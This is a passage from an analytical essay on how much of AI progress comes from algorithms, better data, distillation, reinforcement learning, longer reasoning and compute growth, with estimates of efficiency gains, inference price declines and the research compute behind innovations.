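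The experiments could understate the gap because the training sequences were only 128 tokens long, and the Transformer's main strength is using long contexts. Beam, for comparison, can take in a million tokens.

The ablations also leave out data and post-training, so even a perfect set of them would explain only part of why 2026 models are better than 2020 models.

### How much of this progress is really compute growth

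Drawing on the first version of the paper, Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that much of the measured halving, every eight months or so, of the compute needed for a given performance is an artefact of growing scale. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and nobody changed the algorithm in between. A researcher who measured progress against LSTMs would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, although developers had only bought more compute.

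He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better architectures and optimizers have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data, longer contexts and post-training separately. A commenter on the essay listed many newer techniques that the ablations did not test, including several from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. A co-author replied that the paper was meant to explain an estimate that ended in mid-2023, and that the team considered later techniques important.

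Another commenter doubted that the 2024 study would make the mistake Byrnes describes. Its data include many models from after 2018 that vary in date and compute. If later models had done no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistical method should have found no progress. The objection is good in principle, but date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the method has trouble separating their effects. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues say that efficiency might improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this and assumed that it does not.

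The switch from LSTMs to Transformers also cannot explain the recent estimates that show the fastest progress. Studies of models released between 2023 and 2025 compare Transformers almost entirely with other Transformers, and still find that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent innovations do.

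Growth in training compute makes a large difference to the efficiency gain over the longer history. Forethought uses the first version's totals to compare two cases between 2017 and 2025. With training compute growing as it did, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

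This changes how much credit compute deserves. Over those eight years, the totals amount to efficiency growth of 3.5× a year with growing compute and 1.9× without it. Compute itself grew about 4.2× a year. There are then three ways to divide the growth in effective compute:

| Who gets credit for gains that appear only at larger scale | Compute's share |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | 54% |
| Compute | 76% |
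| Half each, as in the Shapley method | 65% |

The extra gains needed both a better algorithm and larger training runs, so none of the three shares is the single correct answer. The usual calculation, which gives 54%, attributes all of these gains to algorithms. The shares are at least as uncertain as the extrapolation, and the revised, lower totals would change them somewhat.

The distinction also matters for governments that want to limit AI by restricting compute. Sanderson and colleagues argue that such limits cannot stop progress, because some innovations help even in small training runs. But the best combination they tested gave a 3.5× gain, equal to about eleven months of frontier compute growth at 4× a year. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back progress for longer than the usual estimate of 3× algorithmic progress a year suggests.

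Forethought is more sceptical of the reverse policy, in which governments restrict research on algorithms but let training runs keep growing. At a large enough scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and researchers would almost certainly notice. Larger training runs may also reveal the value of methods that look useless today. Forethought therefore warns that slow past progress at fixed compute may be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed but much larger amount.

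## How much of the efficiency gain comes from better data

Experiments that swap one network component for another keep the training text the same, so they don't measure gains from better data. By the usual formula, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, whether the token comes from spam or a worked proof. A developer who replaces the spam with proofs gets a better model for the same compute.

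### How better data saves compute

The simplest method is to filter out text that teaches little. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, an article from February 2026, describes how this worked for a dataset called FineWeb-Edu. Its builders had a large model, Llama-3 70B, rate the educational value of 450,000 documents, and used the ratings to train a much smaller model. They then scored 15 trillion tokens of web text with the smaller model and kept only the documents with high scores. This raised token efficiency roughly eightfold, which means a model of the same size could be trained to the same level with about an eighth of the tokens, and so about an eighth of the compute.

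That figure excludes the compute used for filtering. If the small scoring model had 100 million parameters, processing 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is hundreds of times the compute of a small academic training run, but less than a thousandth of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can also reuse the filtered text for later models.

Developers also choose how to mix web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quality of data from its coverage. Higher quality means better examples of skills that are already in the dataset, while wider coverage means examples of skills that were missing. A carefully filtered collection of web pages may still contain very little about how an accountant builds a financial model.

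Where good text is scarce, developers can have a model write more, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl cites efficiency gains of 6–9× from curation, filtering and synthetic text, and argues that open projects should therefore devote at least 80% of their development compute to data.

Distillation goes further, because the small model learns directly from a stronger model's outputs. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute to train.

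Training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a 33-fold saving if BERT's own training is left out. Including it brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation saved nothing. The saving grows when one large model is used to train many small ones. With ten models like DistilBERT, each would account for 13% of BERT's compute, made up of 10% for its share of BERT's training and 3% for its own.

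The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen about 3× a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that decline to distillation. To the extent that distillation explains the decline, cheaper small models depend on someone paying for larger training runs, though not necessarily the firm that sells the small models.

### The argument that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

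In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits the difference almost entirely to data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

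Millidge compares training a model on better data to coaching a child for an exam. The coached child does much better without being more gifted, and may do worse at things the exam leaves out. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than a model trained on better data, though Millidge agrees that nobody needs a model to be good at that. The gain from better data is therefore narrower than a gain from more compute.

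The Qwen3 comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more data, which takes more compute for a model of the same size. Millidge said he was arguing from experience in the field and had no detailed evidence. He also made exceptions, such as methods that let models learn from problems with checkable answers, and thought architectures and optimizers had begun to change faster again by 2025.

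Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, found the argument plausible but was not sure the numbers supported it, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. His 2024 study had suggested that most of the gain came from using data, rather than parameters, more efficiently. He considers this weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

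The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues seem to leave little room for gains from better data. In the first version of their paper, the changes they studied explain all but a factor of about three of the 22,000-fold gain estimated up to 2023, and in the revised version all but a factor of six or seven. But the 22,000-fold estimate is based on how well models predict Wikipedia articles and similar text. Training data full of mathematics and code would hardly improve those predictions, even if it greatly improved scores on mathematics and coding tests.

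Millidge proposed testing this more directly by training models with an old training recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data and with the same compute, to see whether the gains come from the recipe or the data. He said he would bet heavily on the data.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, two researchers published a small version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in architecture, optimizer and training settings. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

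The researchers trained models with five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination, they looked for the best balance between model size and training tokens at each budget. They compared the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because the prediction task differs between datasets and the losses are therefore not comparable. To calculate a gain, they found the smallest budget at which the newer version matched the older version's score.

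| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (one standard deviation either way) | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 1.24× (1.19–1.29×) | 3.7× |
| Newer data | 1.51× (1.45–1.57×) | 12.0× |
| Both | 1.57× (1.49–1.65×) | about 15× |

Better data therefore saved about three times as much compute as better recipes. But the two gains overlap, since multiplying them (12.0 × 3.7) gives 44×, while the joint gain of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15×, with an interval of 11× to 20×.

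Because the gains from better data and a better recipe overlap, data's share of the credit depends on which change is counted first. This calculation assumes that both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data. If data is counted first, it gives 12× and the recipe adds only 1.25×. If the recipe is counted first, it gives 3.7× and data adds about 4×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain in the first case and 52% in the second. The average of the two, known as the Shapley value, is 72%.

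### Why the scores add up but the savings do not multiply

The researchers also reported that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, which seems to contradict the overlap. They tested all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and another for each dataset explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% came from interactions and noise.

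Adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute savings only if every combination gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in compute. If that number is 10, a 12.0× saving is worth 10.8 points and a 3.7× saving is worth 5.7. Together they should add 16.5 points, which corresponds to a 44× saving, but a joint saving of 15× is worth only 11.8 points.

One possible reason for the difference is that better data and recipes add fewer points in very small training runs. The researchers tested whether points add up using runs of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But a 15× saving on 10¹⁹ FLOP means the newest combination matched the oldest with about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used in that test.

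The additive formula may also fit the grid well overall but overestimate the score of the newest recipe on the newest data. The 88% describes all 49 combinations, whereas the joint gain compares only that one with the oldest recipe on the oldest data. Each score comes from a single training run, so chance could also account for part of the difference. Even if the recipe and the data add points independently, that does not justify multiplying the two savings.

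### Why larger models might give a different answer

The researchers doubted that better data would matter as much at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless documents, while a large model can absorb much more low-quality text without harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer may have to train on the same documents many times, which can work worse than using a larger, less selective dataset. Frontier developers are especially likely to run out of filtered text, because they often train on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends in order to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

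The small size of the old dataset could have the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough for a model of 450 million parameters, which takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The largest budget in the experiment was a little under half of that. Runs too big for OpenWebText would have to repeat its data, so the advantage of newer and larger datasets could grow even as the benefit of filtering shrank.

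The experiment probably undervalues model research more seriously. According to the researchers, the main contribution of model research was to make large training runs possible. As models, datasets and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down too much to finish. Much of the work on architecture went into preventing such failures, which rarely occur at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also does not count the benefits of changes that make a finished model cheaper to run or that help mainly with long texts.

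These omissions help explain why the joint gain of 1.57× a year is so much lower than the usual estimate of 3×. The data tests were also incomplete, since the researchers did not include synthetic text or material written by paid experts. Most of the datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and developers cannot keep improving their data forever just by selecting from a fixed archive.

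The ranking of datasets also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. But OLMES mostly rewards the kind of English found on ordinary web pages, and the datasets would probably have ranked differently on a coding test.

So the experiment supports Millidge's claim for small models and general-knowledge tests, but it cannot show how much of the recent progress in frontier models comes from better data.

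### What developers pay for data

Developers spend billions of dollars on data, but far less than they spend on compute. ForkLog reported in October 2025 that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion that year on experts and training environments. (A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a website or spreadsheet program, where a model is scored on tasks.) OpenAI's research and development cost $19.2 billion that year, according to audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. About $10.6 billion of that went to Microsoft, probably for computing power. The other $8.6 billion had to cover everything else, including researchers' pay. If OpenAI kept to its plan, it spent about 5% of its research and development budget on data, or about a tenth of what it paid Microsoft.

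Anthropic's spending shows a similar gap. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on all compute and infrastructure, including serving customers, in the first nine months of 2026.

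Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up the 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies, which came to about 3.1 times the compute cost of training six leading models released that year. But they counted only the final training runs and left out experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. They also compared the labelling companies' estimated revenue from all customers with the compute cost of only six models.

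Training tasks still cost less than the compute used to train on them. Developers and suppliers interviewed by Barber and Denain early in 2026 mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack cost around $300,000, though one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimated that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. On these figures, the task accounts for 8% to 45% of the combined cost. Buying cheaper but poor tasks can therefore waste more money on compute than it saves.

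Chinese developers pay comparable prices. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. Chinese buyers have begun to run ablations to test whether a dataset improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers for disorganised data. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

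Much of this money goes to the experts who produce and grade training data. Mercor, which recruits them, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Top rates have risen quickly. In October 2025, nearly 10% of the contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earned more than $120 an hour. A year later, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

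Low spending on data does not show that data contributes little. Payments to suppliers don't include the compute that developers use to filter and generate text, or the pay of their own data teams. A cheap input can also be very productive. Developers who budget sensibly decide how much to spend on data by what they expect the next dollar to achieve, which may be little even if earlier improvements in data achieved a great deal. Quality control also limits how fast they can usefully spend more. The founder of one company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that the hard part was managing experts and checking their work, rather than finding them.

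Forecasts of future spending differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they cover different things. OpenAI expected its own spending on experts and environments to reach $8 billion by 2030, while willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, predicts that total data spending will exceed $100 billion a year by then. Further gains might also become more expensive. Forethought notes that developers have so far improved data mostly by extracting what human experts already know. Once models surpass those experts, developers will have to create better examples than any that exist, which Forethought considers possible but harder. AI models would do much of that work, which would take time and compute.

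## Gains made after pretraining

Developers buy training environments for reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. At first, people compared the model's answers, and developers trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. Many problems in mathematics and programming need no human judge, because a computer can compare the result with the correct answer or run the code. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is one reason reinforcement learning became central to models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

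Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model write 16 answers to each mathematics problem and compared each answer's score with the group's average. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that can already solve some of the problems.

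Before answering, models trained this way write out long chains of intermediate steps and often correct themselves. Generating ten times as much text takes at least ten times as much compute.

Gains made after pretraining make it harder to separate algorithms from compute. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a new method, but much of its value came from giving developers two new ways to spend compute, on more reinforcement learning and on longer answers. The extra compute would have achieved much less without the method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists reasoning among the changes that cannot really be expressed as efficiency.

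### What reasoning was worth in pretraining compute

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express the improvement from reasoning models as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the increase in pretraining compute that would have raised an ordinary model's score by the same amount. Their report for Epoch AI, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to compare each reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably based on. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1.

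They also compared two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests, the gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

Users can switch Claude 3.7's extended thinking on or off, so Ho and Berg could estimate how much it contributed. Reasoning training and extended thinking each accounted for about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 3× each. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers.

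Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20, bringing the total to 20 to 60 times what Claude 3.5 wrote. A model with ten times the pretraining compute would also need more compute to run, about 3.2 times as much per token if its developer followed Chinchilla scaling. The reasoning model would still need roughly 6 to 19 times as much compute per answer as that larger model. Someone has to pay for this extra compute with every answer, whereas the developer's saving on pretraining is a single sum.

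The gain varied by task. Claude 3.7 with its largest thinking budget gained four times as much on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did hardly better than ordinary ones at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points.

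Tasks with checkable answers are easier to train on, which probably explains much of this pattern. There are exceptions, such as a test of creative, open-ended answers on which several reasoning models beat the much larger GPT-4.5. Because benchmarks consist mostly of checkable tasks, they may exaggerate how much reasoning helps in ordinary work.

The 10× estimate could be too low, because the curve for the GPT models doesn't account for other improvements in software. If later GPT models also had better algorithms, only part of their advantage came from compute, so matching a reasoning model through compute alone would take more extra compute than the curve suggests. Ho and Berg also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

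Progress sped up after reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its capability index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports an acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

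### Spending more on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* forecast that this growth would slow to about 4× a year once reinforcement learning took up much of the training budget. Developers have published too little for Epoch AI to work out the actual trend.

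To measure what the extra compute buys, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours, with most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted this curve to the share of new problems that the model solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and using a hundred times achieves 99%. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

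A few changes raised the performance ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, for example, lifted it from 52% to 61%. Many other popular techniques only helped the model approach the same ceiling sooner, and some methods that led at small computing budgets fell behind at large ones. The best recipe's results were also predictable, since a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000.

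Each ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model, with 17 billion active parameters, matched the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That comparison leaves out the larger model's extra pretraining. It is also hard to tell from a short run how close the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a curve that levels off and a line that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute both fit closely over a limited range of compute.

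In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained small models on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

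Reinforcement learning mostly made the chess models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally. It helped much less when Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, and by that measure more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before. If large language models behave the same way, a developer with a weak pretrained model will struggle to catch up through reinforcement learning alone.

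### Spending more on each answer

When OpenAI announced o1, it published charts showing that the model's AIME score rose with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and for thinking. A hundred times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The researcher Toby Ord concluded that developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match a hundredfold increase in thinking.

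Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the figure of 10,000. The charts contain few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their compute axes. Methods have also improved since. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe gained more than twice as much as an older standard method each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by enabling models to make good use of longer answers, so developers have to pay for both the training and the longer answers.

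Letting a model think for longer eventually stops improving its results. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models' test scores with the number of tokens they used to reach them. Among the models released in each half-year, scores rose more slowly as token use increased, then levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually make use of more tokens, but the gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend across releases.

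Within limits, a model can make up for less training compute by thinking longer. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25×, but these token counts differ by only 14×. The gap in compute used on the test is smaller still because the smaller models use less compute per token. With 3.2 times fewer parameters, for example, they would need about 4.6 times as much compute as the larger models.

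How much training compute affects the gain from extra tokens depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, and on a scientific programming test it gained about five times as much from each extra token. On a test of customer-service tasks with tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the hardest tests.

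Higher spending on an answer can also mean the task was bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model, like a person, has to do more work on a longer project. If the model's cost stays the same fraction of a person's cost as projects get longer, it is not succeeding by thinking ever more for the same amount of work. A rise in tokens per task is therefore weak evidence that progress depends on inference compute.

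### The price of a fixed capability

The price of running models at a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match various scores on six tests and found that the price per token fell by between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×. The fastest declines began after January 2024. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, whose price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer.

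Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the price of running a whole test, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted an equation relating the logarithm of that price to the model's score and the date. The coefficient on the date gives the yearly fall at a fixed score. Their main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score:

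| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware (90% confidence interval) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9×) |

The second row is meant to remove the effect of shrinking profit margins. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. To get the third row, Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43, assuming the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. They attribute the remaining gain of roughly 3× to algorithms in the broad sense, including better data and distillation.

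"Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", the cited hardware source, implies dividing by 1.3, which would give about 3.5×. The more recent estimate of 1.49× a year would give 3.1×, so the choice matters little. Chips may also have become better at running models than their arithmetic speed suggests, which would matter more. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6×. If chips had improved in the same way in 2024 and 2025, the 3.2× would shrink to about 1.8×.

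The result also depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted price fell 1.9× a year on Mock AIME and rose slightly on GPQA Diamond. They argue that the developers of the added models had other aims, such as speed. In a separate analysis of narrow score ranges on GPQA Diamond, the price before adjusting for hardware fell 31× a year for the best models and 1.7× for the weakest.

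Even a competitive price covers only the cost of running a model, which developers can reduce by spending more to train a smaller one. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by a factor of 1.7 each year relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size for their training compute. If the cheapest models followed this trend, it could explain a good part of the 3.2×. Distillation also lowers prices. A price decline of 3× a year therefore doesn't confirm that training efficiency improves at the same rate.

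Other estimates of the fall in price are much higher. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies a 64-fold fall each year on two programming tests. Ruiloba Portilla found a median of 73× for running the Artificial Analysis index. A weighted average of the same trends was 32,000×, but dropped to 27× after excluding one performance level where the expensive o1 distorted the result. In its 2026 article on inference costs, Epoch AI settled on a rough 5–10× a year. In its example, scoring about 27% on a difficult mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

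The best models have meanwhile become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a test on the top-scoring model rose 3× to 18× a year, because frontier gains required larger models and longer reasoning. Among the best-value models, holding price constant cut the measured rate of progress by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by only about 15% on Mock AIME. Developers may therefore earn less each year from an old capability while customers spend more on the newest one.

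### What counting only pretraining compute gets wrong

Studies based on text prediction understate software progress because they miss most of the gains from post-training. If a study uses test scores instead, it overstates software progress when it leaves out the compute spent on reinforcement learning and longer answers. Leaving out that compute can also make GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5 look as if it came entirely from software.

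The missing training compute was a minor problem for the first reasoning models. Ho and Berg thought these models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were based on, so omitting the extra would overstate their efficiency by less than 20%. Thinking time mattered more, accounting for about 3× of the 10× gain in the Claude comparison.

A single jump of this size can dominate the results of a study that covers a short period. Suppose software otherwise improves 3× a year, and a one-time gain of 10× falls within a two-year study. The measured rate of software progress becomes 3 × √10 ≈ 9.5× a year. Crediting the half of the gain that comes from thinking (a factor of √10) to compute instead lowers the rate to about 5.3×. In a five-year study, the full 10× gain would raise the rate only to about 4.8×. This may partly explain why studies of models from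 2023 to 2025 find faster software progress than studies of earlier models.

In the two-year example, growth in training compute accounts for 38% of the growth in effective compute if the whole jump counts as software progress, 45% if the half from thinking is left out, and 56% without the jump. Anson Ho's best guess of 10× a year includes post-training compute but not the compute used to produce answers, so part of that rate may be progress that users pay for each time they run the model.

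## How much computing the search for better algorithms takes

Researchers have to use compute to find a new method and check that it works before it can save compute in a finished model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the steps inside the company. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that worked to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

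Developers first test most ideas in small models, where a test takes little compute. The promising ones need larger tests, because their gains can grow or shrink with scale. These larger tests can easily use most of the compute. If a developer tries 1,000 ideas at 10²⁰ FLOP each, 50 of them again at 10²², and three at 10²⁴, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the last three tests account for 83% of it.

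### What developers spend besides the final run

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI and the spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the training compute of the models each Chinese company released, assuming a one-quarter delay between spending and release. They converted the compute into chip-hours, assuming chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. For example, at 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

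| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The remainder paid for the search for algorithms, but also for generating training data and for training models that the companies never released. The shares are of spending, and final runs probably have a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

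A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn what works from the companies ahead of it. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, one of which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without these models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

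### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the total compute used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Many of the 36 innovations took little computing power to develop. The experiments for the original Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in a little over a day. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, in several cases because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so checking the result doesn't take a full training run. Such methods can still require many chips at once. Work on ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

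Among algorithmic innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14× a year. Cheaper computing explains only part of this growth, since performance per dollar improved about 1.3× a year by the estimate Barnett used. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. But frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year, so these experiments have been shrinking relative to the largest training runs.

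Barnett also estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. The share is about the same under a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The count doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an innovation that saves 1% counts as much as one that saves 90%. Of the two changes that seem to have mattered most up to 2023, the Transformer took little computing to find, but the Chinchilla correction took a lot.

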